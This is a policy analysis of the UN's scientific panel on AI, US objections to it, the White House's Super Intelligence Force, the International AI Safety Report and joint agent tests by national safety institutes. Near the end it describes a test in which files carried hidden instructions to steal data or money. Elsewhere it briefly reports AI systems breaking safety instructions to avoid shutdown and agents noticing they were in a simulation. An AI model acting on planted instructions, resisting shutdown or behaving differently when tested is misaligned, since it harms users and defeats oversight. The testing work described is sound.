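On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States had asked for a recorded vote, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to AP. Ukraine supported the Panel's creation but abstained because it objected to the Russian member.

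Kratsios went further at the AI summit in New Delhi later that month. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said in a speech that the White House published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that rules for AI should be local because they had to suit particular people, and complained that the Global Dialogue had "a general atmosphere of fear". He did not mention the Panel, so the detailed American case against it comes mainly from the statement that Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the US Mission to the UN, made before the vote.

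### Which reasons apply to a scientific panel?

Lovelace objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Taken literally, her wording leaves room for a panel with a different design. Some of her reasons would disappear if another organisation ran it or chose the members differently.

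| Reason | Against a regulator | Against a panel that only assesses evidence | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Strong | Weak, because a panel can't give orders | A purely advisory role, which the UN Panel already has |
| Overreach of the UN's mandate | Arguable | Weak | A host outside the UN |
| Authoritarian influence | Strong | Moderate, because members could affect what a report covers | Rules on conflicts of interest and dissent, or a panel of allies |
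| Harm to innovation | Depends on the rules | Weak and indirect | No change of host or selection rule |
| Opaque choice of members | Moderate | Moderate | Published criteria and reasons for each choice |

### Sovereignty and the UN's mandate

Lovelace said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies. A regulator might well require the US to cede authority, for example by deciding whether an American company could release a model. But the UN Panel only publishes annual reports on existing research, and the US government had the same legal powers after the first report as before it.

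The countries that supported the Panel care about sovereignty too. In a joint statement with China, the Group of 77 (2026), which speaks for developing countries at the UN, said that international frameworks for AI must uphold sovereignty. The group also hoped that impartial scientific advice would help its members develop "technological autonomy". This hope is reasonable, because a government that can't test a model or assess the research has to rely on the seller's description of the model, and the seller is often American.

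Kratsios used the word differently in New Delhi. By "real AI sovereignty" he meant that countries should own and use the best available technology, keep their data at home and make their own decisions. He offered American chips, models and loans to help them do so. But a country that buys its AI from abroad has a greater need for independent advice about it, so his argument for local control is also a fairly good argument for a scientific panel.

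Lovelace's second reason was that the Panel and the Dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. This is weak as a legal claim. The UN Charter requires the General Assembly to start studies that promote cooperation in economic, social, educational and other fields, and a report on the effects of AI easily fits that description. The United States had also led a General Assembly resolution on AI less than two years earlier.

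The complaint is more persuasive as a view about priorities. The UN has limited money, and a large contributor may prefer to spend it on peacekeeping or food aid. But American delegates make this complaint about all sorts of UN business, including the resolution on the former Soviet republics, so it is weak evidence of what they think about AI. The US also doesn't object to every UN expert body. At the start of the same February meeting, the Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the unit that inspects the UN's own management, and nobody asked for a vote.

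If the mandate were the real obstacle, the United States should be willing to accept a similar panel at the OECD or an independent scientific organisation. The rest of Lovelace's statement makes that less certain, because she promised support only for "like-minded nations" that encourage AI development.

### Authoritarian influence and the choice of members

According to AP, Lovelace warned that authoritarian governments might influence international bodies to spread "controlled surveillance societies". This would be a serious danger if the body were a regulator, because China and Russia could use a vote on global rules to restrict political speech or slow American companies.

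The members of a scientific panel have less power, but they still decide what to study and how to describe it. A member under pressure from home might try to shorten a chapter on state surveillance or weaken its conclusions. The Ukrainian delegate was more specific, saying that the Russian nominee had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest.

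China or Russia is unlikely to control the body outright, since two of its 40 members are Chinese and one is Russian. Two are American. All members serve in a personal capacity, but that protects a scientist less if their government can punish them for an unwelcome finding. Either government's influence would depend heavily on whether a single member could block a finding.

Some governments that supported the Panel had related worries and proposed procedures to address them. The British delegate urged the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. The European Union called on them to protect the Panel's scientific independence. A published register of interests would also help, and members who disagreed with a conclusion could explain why in the report.

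A panel limited to democracies would answer the American objection more fully. But it would lose Chinese experts, who know the most about Chinese models, and many governments would probably see it as a Western project. Those seem like large disadvantages to accept in order to exclude three members out of 40.

The United States does take part in some cooperation on AI that includes authoritarian states. About a week after the vote, it signed the Delhi Declaration alongside China, and in September it agreed to hold direct talks with the Chinese government about AI. Diplomats can leave those talks or refuse to sign the next declaration, but a panel of independent scientists will publish its findings whether or not the US government likes them. This lack of control over the findings may explain the American position better than the presence of two Chinese scientists does.

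Lovelace also objected to the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. Guterres, the Secretary-General, recommended them, and the Assembly voted on the whole list at once. Guterres replied that they came from more than 2,600 candidates and that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's own office for digital technologies had carried out an independent review.

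His reply shows that there was plenty of competition, but it doesn't explain why these 40 were chosen. Calling the review "independent" is also an overstatement, since all three reviewers belong to the UN system and one is an office in the Secretariat, which Guterres runs. The United States therefore had a fair complaint about the selection process. The Group of 77 had also asked for a transparent, merit-based process, although it praised the result for including experts from many regions.

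This would be the easiest of the five problems to solve. The UN could publish its criteria and a short explanation of each choice, or ask national academies of science to nominate candidates, as universities did for American climate scientists. But these steps alone would probably not have changed the American vote, because Lovelace also told the Assembly that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

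### Innovation

The administration's economic argument is that too much attention to danger will prevent useful technology from spreading. In New Delhi Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power, which he thinks could have brought abundance if countries had not abandoned it for decades. He said focusing policy on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and keeps poorer countries out of the AI economy.

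This can be true of regulation. A large company can afford lawyers and repeated safety tests, while a start-up may not be able to. A panel that reviews published research imposes almost none of these costs. It would affect innovation only later, if a report alarmed the public or led a government to pass a bad law.

A report can also reduce fear, because an honest assessment of the evidence should identify exaggerated risks as well as real ones. The UN Panel's mandate covers the opportunities of AI along with its dangers. Its first report had chapters on useful applications and economic effects, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

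The nuclear comparison supports Kratsios less than he suggests. Fear and regulation did hold nuclear power back, but accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl caused much of the fear. An industry that depends on public confidence therefore has a strong interest in finding problems before the public does.

Kratsios partly accepts this. In the same speech he said that lack of trust and uncertainty about regulation were the two main things slowing the use of AI in the United States. The British delegate made almost the same point at the UN, calling trust an "essential ingredient" for the wide use of AI. Independent assessments are one way to earn that trust, and they may work better than assurances from companies that want to sell AI or a government that wants to export it.

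Developing countries don't seem to share the fear that a panel would isolate them. Many voted for it. In the consultations before the first Global Dialogue, governments ranked help with building their own capacity above safety, while most of the other groups put safety first.

### The case that reports lead to regulation

A defender of the American position could concede most of this and still have a good argument that the UN Panel is the first stage of a process that ends in binding rules, regardless of its own mandate. The General Assembly created the Panel and the Global Dialogue in a single resolution. The Group of 77 wants the Panel's findings to inform the Dialogue and has called for "comprehensive international frameworks" for AI. Guterres wants governments to agree on a framework for AI risk by late 2027. The climate panel has already helped to bring about a treaty in its own field.

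The United States could refuse to sign a treaty on AI, but it couldn't so easily stop India or Brazil from citing the Panel when they regulated American products. Kratsios told an audience in New Delhi that about a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, more than three-quarters of them outside the United States. Foreign laws can therefore affect most of these companies' users without American consent.

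The United States also has less to gain from the Panel than most countries do. CAISSI, the government's AI testing centre in the Commerce Department, has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to some models before release. An administration with this access may expect to learn little from the Panel's summary of published papers, which it can read for free anyway.

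Finally, Washington has other ways to cooperate with countries it trusts. At a June summit on the supply of chips and minerals, it persuaded 34 other nations to sign a statement favouring growth in AI. According to CSIS, the administration would rather set standards by getting other countries to use American technology than by negotiating with them at the UN.

This strategy is coherent, but if a panel's findings are sound, the US is objecting that other governments will be better informed and may act on what they learn. Officials can't easily say this in public, which may be one reason they talk about sovereignty.

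### How supporters reply

Guterres argued that the Panel would let all countries discuss AI "on an equal footing", whatever their technical ability. This answers the charge that the UN wants to dictate policy, since a country that understands the evidence is harder to pressure. But the argument gives the United States little reason to join, because the US already has more expertise than any other country. The Group of 77 mostly restated the case for including poorer countries and regretted that anyone had called a vote.

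Tanner and colleagues note that the Panel's co-chairs decided not to make recommendations in the first report because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This makes it harder to claim that the Panel is really a regulator, but it doesn't remove the American worry, because governments can still use the findings to justify regulation.

Opposing the Panel may also be a poor way to prevent regulation. The European Union passed its AI Act before the Panel existed, and American states have passed AI laws too. Governments that regulate with little evidence may well choose rules that cost a lot and prevent little harm. An administration worried about "burdensome regulations" therefore has some reason to want foreign officials to get good scientific advice.

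CSIS criticised the American position on strategic grounds. The AI Action Plan promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, yet Kratsios seemed determined to shrink those bodies' role instead of leading them, which left a gap that China was ready to fill. In 2026 China pressed on with its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement. But participants in a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise pointed out that none of the signatories was Western and few were African, and some thought it was mostly for show. So far China has not made very much of the opportunity created by America's absence.

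The same participants agreed that American engagement would improve any international forum's chances of success. That is surely true, but it doesn't give the United States a reason to take part. Supporters would do better to offer something Washington lacks, such as reports of AI accidents from countries where American officials have few contacts.

American companies have been less hostile than their government. Microsoft and Meta took part in the launch of the Global Dialogue in 2025, although Meta also urged other countries to follow the administration's Action Plan. Attending can help companies appear responsible and meet foreign customers, so it is weak evidence that they would share sensitive information with a panel.

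The administration has been more flexible than Kratsios's speeches suggest. Brookings sees the American signature on the Delhi Declaration as a possible sign of openness to voluntary cooperation, because the text refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. The Paris declaration was also non-binding, though, so the subject may have mattered more. The Delhi text was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI, which suited American exporters. In July 2026 the United States also sent Katie Strickland, an adviser in Kratsios's office, to speak at the first full session of the Global Dialogue. She talked about economic growth and using AI in ways that preserve liberty.

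### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In late September 2026 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies promised to strengthen their internal controls, let outside auditors assess the safety of their systems and meet regularly to agree on good practice. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that he still opposed new regulation because he thought it would hold the US back in competing with China.

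Days later Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force would consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. Clayton is a lawyer who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes him as saying of AI that "the risk of not being first is high."

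The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The period ends on about 12 February 2027. By then the Force is supposed to give Trump a report on AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

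At the same meeting the Force agreed to commission a separate risk report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council has up to 24 members from industry, universities and government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability".

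The Force is also building a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards. Its leaders told the companies they would not tolerate late warnings. The reported charter raises the question of whether the law should require these warnings, but participants at the first meeting did not discuss any new laws. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress.

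All this weakens one part of the American objection, because the administration can no longer easily argue that questions about controlling AI are too speculative for a scientific body. In September 2025 Kratsios told the Security Council that existential risk was an "ideological fixation". About a year later the White House was asking its own scientists to examine whether people can control advanced models, which is close to the subject of the UN Panel's paper on the Hugging Face break-in. Not everyone in the administration has changed their mind, though. The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report* says that Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, called AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist in early October.

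The objection to international advice remains. The White House said the Force would work with AI developers, consumer and civil liberties groups, industry, and federal and state law enforcement, but listed no foreign governments or scientists. The June executive order on access to models created a classified process for deciding which models it covers, so the government may be unable to share some of what it learns. If the science advisers publish their report, foreign experts could use it like any other source, but they would have had no part in choosing its questions.

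The doubts the administration raised about the UN's independence may also apply to its own advisers. Trump chooses the members of his science council. CAISI is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, but the White House recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A foreign government that wanted impartial advice on American models would have good reason to seek a second opinion.

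## What has the UN's scientific panel on AI done over US opposition?

The UN Panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 and a brief on the Hugging Face break-in in September, but has not yet produced a full annual report. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members but could not stop their work, because they review existing research and need no government's approval for what they write.

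### What the Panel may do

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the resolution that created the Panel, asks for one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Panel can also publish shorter thematic briefs when it thinks they are needed. It must work from existing research, and it may not prescribe policy or deal with military AI. The resolution gives it no right to demand information from companies or governments.

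The military exclusion is hard to apply because a model that can break into a company's network could probably break into an army's too. So far the Panel has treated hacking by AI agents as a civilian subject.

### The forty members

More than 2,600 candidates from over 140 countries answered an open call in the autumn of 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. The resolution told the Secretary-General to look for expertise, a mix of disciplines and a balance of regions and sexes, and to consider governments' nominees. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve. The General Assembly appointed 19 women and 21 men, whose terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

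The US government voted against the panel, but two of the panel's 40 members are American, the most the rules allow from any one country. Only China and Germany also have two. The members have 37 nationalities in all. The Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, both come from American universities. The Chinese members are Haitao Song and Jian Wang.

Counting members by nationality also understates the panel's American ties. Tony Oweke found in a June 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations that four members have their main jobs at big American technology companies. SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN* names two members who work for such companies: Joëlle Barral, a Frenchwoman who leads research and engineering at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian researcher at Microsoft.

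At their first meeting the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. One co-chair has to come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

### Money and staff

The General Assembly gave the Panel no new budget. It asked the Secretary-General to find staff "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. According to *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), the donors so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. The Panel's report did not give the amounts or any conditions.

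The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the panel's secretariat, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. Oweke writes that governments had not wanted that office to run the secretariat. UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and governments worried about self-serving advice, so they asked for help from across the UN system. The office leads the secretariat anyway, although the UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

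### Writing a report in under five months

The members divided into seven working groups. Any member could read another group's drafts or attend its meetings, and the whole Panel met online every week. They first met in person in Madrid in April 2026. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary* (2026), a machine-generated transcript, records Bengio describing the process to the General Assembly on 19 June. He said that after Madrid most members had two or three meetings a week.

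In Madrid, the members also agreed that no one could veto a conclusion, even one they strongly objected to. Each member would read the finished text and either approve it or have their disagreement stated at the end. Bengio said that nobody asked for a disagreement to be included, because the members negotiated until they could all accept the text.

After the members were appointed, Minkara (2026), of the UN's Washington information centre, wrote that the UN planned a full annual report for July. Bengio explained that there wasn't enough time for a comprehensive report, so the members called theirs preliminary. The full report should be ready for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

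### What the preliminary report found

The report covers seven domains:

- AI science and where the technology is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic effects
- security, other systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported very fast progress in AI capabilities. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for general-purpose models, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The Panel also cited a study finding that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. But it noted that AI was still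 unreliable, sometimes got facts wrong and did worse in many languages.

The Panel wrote at length about AI's benefits and the conditions they depend on. In India, for example, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening saved many patients' sight because an existing network of clinics could treat them afterwards.

The Panel compared American and Danish data on jobs. Employment among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while the Danish data showed almost no effect. The Panel concluded that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only workers aged 22 to 25, so the two findings may not be comparable.

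Some of the harms it described are already happening, including sexual deepfakes, AI-assisted cyberattacks and chatbots whose flattery has been linked to several deaths. It also warned that there is no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

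The Panel calls the danger that proof will come too late the "evidence dilemma". Bengio told the General Assembly that researchers need months or years to study an effect and publish the results, while companies deploy the technology in the meantime. He thought governments should therefore consider how much is at stake as well as how strong the evidence is. This is ordinary risk management, and it leaves open how cautious a government should be and what it should give up to be that cautious.

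### How much of the evidence came from companies?

The Panel complained that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. It contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, which independent assessors examine.

Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel then relied on much the same evidence. They argue that its claims about capabilities rest heavily on material from developers and people close to them, such as benchmark scores and the estimate of how fast task lengths are growing. They also argue that the Panel never explained how it corrected for this.

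The first half of this criticism is a little harsh. The Panel took its benchmark data from Epoch AI, a research group, not a developer, although a chart of the best published scores may include some that companies reported about their own models. The Panel's mandate also limits it to existing research, and a lot of that comes from companies. The second half is fairer, because the Panel could easily mark in the full report which figures a company supplied about its own product and which someone else had checked.

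### How findings reach governments

The co-chairs can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. At the June briefing, the Group of 77 asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", while India wanted the Panel to avoid prescribing policy. France urged the Panel not to be afraid to sound the alarm. Bengio replied that recommendations were not the Panel's job.

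The Panel's main audience is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss AI. Estonia and El Salvador chaired the first one, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the report came out. The United States attended and sent a speaker. Guterres advised governments "do not wait" when he launched the report (UN News, 2026).

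The Dialogue can't make rules, but the resolution instructs the co-chairs of its 2027 meeting to consult governments and agree on non-binding "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into the UN's review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that promised the Panel. This part of the design gives the most support to the American suspicion that a scientific report is a first step towards regulation.

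The Panel occasionally comes close to recommending policy. For example, it suggested that a Global Fund on AI proposed by Guterres "may help" countries that lack computing power and skills. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* criticised the fund as the Panel's "proposed response" to the concentration of AI power, so at least some readers took the suggestion as a recommendation.

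### Governments don't approve the text

Unlike the IPCC, the UN Panel does not have governments approve the summary of each report. The UN says the Panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", and the Panel says it had full discretion over what went into its report.

According to Oweke, who took part in the negotiations, developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, and a greater role in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides also couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that doesn't say who should write the Panel's rules of procedure. At the IPCC and IPBES, a meeting of all the member governments decides the rules.

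Oweke warns that if a panel excludes governments completely, they may find its results irrelevant. For now, though, the UN Panel is probably better off not needing their approval. If it had copied the IPCC's consensus rule, an American delegate could have held up any sentence about the concentration of computing power or the risks of American models.

No government has committed itself to the findings, so the 117 countries that voted for the panel's members can ignore its report as freely as the United States can.

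The panel's lack of published rules is a more immediate problem. Britain asked the members in February to publish their procedures, but in July Tucker and colleagues still could not find an account of how the members weighed evidence, chose priorities or decided what counted as consensus. Bengio's speech describing the sign-off answers part of this, but it does not replace published rules.

### Breadth, depth and political balance

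The seven domain chapters total about 18 pages. The chapter on economic effects is only about a page long, which is very little for a subject on which many governments will want advice.

The critics disagree about what the Panel should have covered instead. Tucker and colleagues think it favoured frontier AI and catastrophic risk over the harm existing systems do, and they note that these priorities match the research of some prominent members. They also accuse it of dwelling on the failings of current rules instead of building on laws such as the EU's AI Act. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, thinks it overlooked the people behind the technology, though he approves of a line attributing harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. India asked for equal attention to the ways poorer countries could benefit.

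An 18-page report could not have satisfied all of them, and the resolution requires the Panel to cover opportunities, risks and impacts. Pouget and colleagues predicted this trade-off in 2024, when they argued that a UN report would have to be broad to win wide support. The thematic briefs are the Panel's best answer, because each can cover one subject in depth, as the brief on the Hugging Face break-in did. Ressa said the members had discussed further briefs on the environment, child safety and how well existing AI rules work. Oweke cautions that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

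Searching for agreement also makes a report milder. Ressa acknowledged this in June, when she told governments they would be getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to set out competing views and say how confident it is in each finding. That would improve its reports, particularly on loss of control, where readers most need to know how much the experts disagree.

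The United States objected to the Panel's membership on the grounds that authoritarian governments might influence the Panel. The preliminary report shows little sign of this. Its Chinese members and its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, recorded no disagreement with a text that warns of "authoritarian capture" if a few firms and countries control AI. That is only weak reassurance, since the warning doesn't name a country and so is easy for anyone to accept. Ressa said that the members found it "remarkably easy" to agree across national lines, but she has an obvious interest in saying so.

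Outsiders can't check, because the Panel restricts access to its meetings and documents. Tucker and colleagues want it to publish summaries of its deliberations. Summaries without names seem safer, since naming the speakers might get a member from China or Russia in trouble at home.

### Conflicts of interest

The dispute over money began with the preliminary report. Tucker and colleagues pointed out in July that the Panel had named its donors but published no declarations of its members' interests. They stressed that this was "not evidence of capture", but complained that readers had to take the members' independence on trust.

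On 25 September 2026, four days after the brief on the Hugging Face break-in, Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). The investigation reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

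A tie to someone who funded a company is less direct than a salary from that company, and it doesn't show that anyone changed a finding. The preliminary report was unflattering to the industry. But money can influence which subjects researchers consider important, and readers can't detect that from the text. The four members employed by American technology companies have a clearer conflict of interest, which everyone knew about when the General Assembly appointed them.

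To guard against conflicts of interest, the resolution requires candidates for the Panel to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. Ressa told the General Assembly that members raise concerns about undue influence with one another. She also mentioned confidentiality rules and limits on the role of anyone who assists members.

All of this happens in private, which is a weakness. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues recommend publishing the declarations and setting up a similar committee, with rules for when a member must step aside. They also recommend pooling donations so that no donor's money can be matched to a particular piece of work.

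These reforms are easy, and the UN should adopt them before the full report. The panel would still have some links to the industry, because industry funds so much AI research that excluding everyone with a connection would exclude much of the expertise. Even Tech Policy Press, which published Tucker and colleagues' criticism, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

### What American absence has cost

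The Panel has not lost any members because of American opposition. Two Americans serve on it, and so do employees of American companies. The opposition has not visibly reduced the evidence available to the Panel either, since the Panel reviews existing research and would have no right to secret company data even if the US government supported it.

US opposition hasn't scared American companies away from the UN either. In July 2026 the ITU set up a commission on using AI for good, whose members included the heads of Amazon and Nvidia, the president of Microsoft and a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission*. But joining a commission with a country's president and several ministers is good publicity, so it doesn't show that these companies would give independent scientists their test results.

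US opposition has probably cost the Panel some money. The United States is not among its donors, though support from Spain, Germany and Japan has kept the work going. In his June speech, Bengio asked governments to pay for more in-person meetings. The Panel has not published accounts, so outsiders can't tell how large the shortfall is or whether a friendlier US administration would have covered it.

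The Panel's larger loss is influence over the American companies that build most frontier models. The US government rejects the Panel and has asked American advisers for a separate report on some of the same risks. It is too early to measure this loss, because the Panel has published only two papers and governments have had little time to act on them.

American opposition could still matter in 2027, when the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's mandate as part of the review of the Global Digital Compact. The United States would need many more allies than the one it had in the February 2026 vote to close the Panel down, but it could press for a narrower mandate in return for not forcing another vote.

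## What have the International AI Safety Report and the institutes' network achieved?

The International AI Safety Report and the network of national AI safety institutes are both older than the UN Panel and began with the US government's participation. The Report gives governments a long summary of the evidence each year, and the network has published three joint tests and some guidance on how to test models. The US government has since left the Report's advisory panel. It still belongs to the network but took no part in the latest joint test.

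| | International AI Safety Report | Institutes' network |
|---|---|---|
| Began | After the Bletchley summit of November 2023 | San Francisco, November 2024 |
| Members | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers | Nine countries and the EU |
| Main products | A yearly report and occasional updates | Joint tests and guidance for testers |
| Who runs it | Britain pays for it and shares the secretariat with a Canadian institute | Britain coordinates |
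| US government | On the panel in 2025, absent in 2026 | Still a member |

### How the Report gets written

The British government commissioned the Report, and the AI Security Institute houses its secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, shares the work. A team of more than 30 writers, led by Bengio, has full control of the text.

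In the review process described by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), specialists comment on early drafts. The combined draft then goes to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to companies and campaign groups. The writers accept the comments they find convincing. A government can criticise a sentence through its nominee but, unlike at the IPCC, it can't hold up the report until the sentence changes.

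This lets the Report's team work quickly. The first full edition came out in January 2025, 14 months after the Bletchley summit. The writers finished it on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had done much better on hard programming and reasoning tests, and Bengio simply added a note about the results at the front. In October 2025 the team published an interim update because, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. The 2026 edition has 220 pages, so it can go into far more detail than the UN Panel's preliminary report.

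The Report's stated purpose is to give policymakers evidence, and it makes no policy recommendations. This also makes it easier for governments as different as China, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and Britain to nominate people to one panel. Bengio, the Report's chair, told Transformer that an international agreement on AI would be in countries' rational interest. He said he was speaking as a researcher and not as chair, but that may not do much to reassure an administration that rejects global governance of AI.

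The 2026 International AI Safety Report covers only risks from the most capable systems. It no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright or environmental damage, partly to avoid repeating the UN Panel's work. This division of work looks a lot like the two-report plan that Pouget and colleagues proposed in 2024. They couldn't find a host for the quicker report, but Britain fills that role for now.

### The missing American adviser

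Thirty countries nominated members of the advisory panel for the 2025 edition. The American member was Saif M. Khan of the Commerce Department, according to the list that Bengio and colleagues printed. The number fell to 29 for 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and the United States was the only country to leave.

Bengio said that the US government commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department did not answer a request for comment, so it is unclear whether officials disliked the contents or were avoiding international agreements in general. The 2025 edition was complete before Joe Biden left office, so the change fits the wider shift in American policy under Trump.

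The Report lost little expertise, because American academics and companies kept contributing. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were senior advisers to both editions, and OpenAI joined the reviewers in 2026. The Chinese company Zhipu reviewed only the first edition, although China's government still nominated an adviser.

The American government's absence probably matters more after publication. An official who has spent months reading drafts can explain the findings to colleagues and tell them which parts to take seriously. Khan worked in the department that tests AI models for the US government, so he was in a good position to do this.

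### Three joint tests

The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. NIST, the US standards institute, says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that its testing centre founded the network. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

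The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot test in 2024. The second exercise, published in June 2025, tested how models behaved in conversations in different languages. The third covered AI agents, and the network released it at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). All ten members except the United States put their names to the second and third reports.

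*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise. In the part Singapore led, testers gave two unnamed models simulated tools and asked them to carry out tasks in nine languages. Some requests were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. In a third group the danger was easy to miss, such as a request to post several tweets, one of which contained a password.

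People then judged whether each agent had behaved safely. The larger model passed 46% of the time on average and the smaller one 23%. In the earlier test of conversations, pass rates reached about 99% in some categories. The comparison is rough because the two exercises used different models and tasks, but it suggests that a model that refuses to describe a crime may still help commit one when it has tools.

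The smaller model's 77% failure rate covers more than harmful actions, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or couldn't use the tools properly. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed because the agent couldn't carry them out. The sample was also small, with 156 tasks per model in each language, each run only once.

The most useful finding may be that AI models can be unreliable graders. Testers often use one model to grade another because human graders are slow and expensive. Seah and colleagues tried two models as graders and found that their grades differed from people's in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and the language. The models' grades were usually too lenient. One model failed to identify a request to move money out of stolen accounts as malicious. A government that relied on such grading would tend to think agents safer than they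 are.

A few agents also noticed they were in a simulation, which may have changed how they behaved. The testers concluded that future tests needed more realistic tools.

In the other part of the exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two openly available models on existing collections of hacking problems. The aim of the whole exercise was to learn how to test agents, so the work is useful to other testers but much less so to a minister, who can't act on a weakness in "Model B" without knowing which product it is.

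### Who does the work

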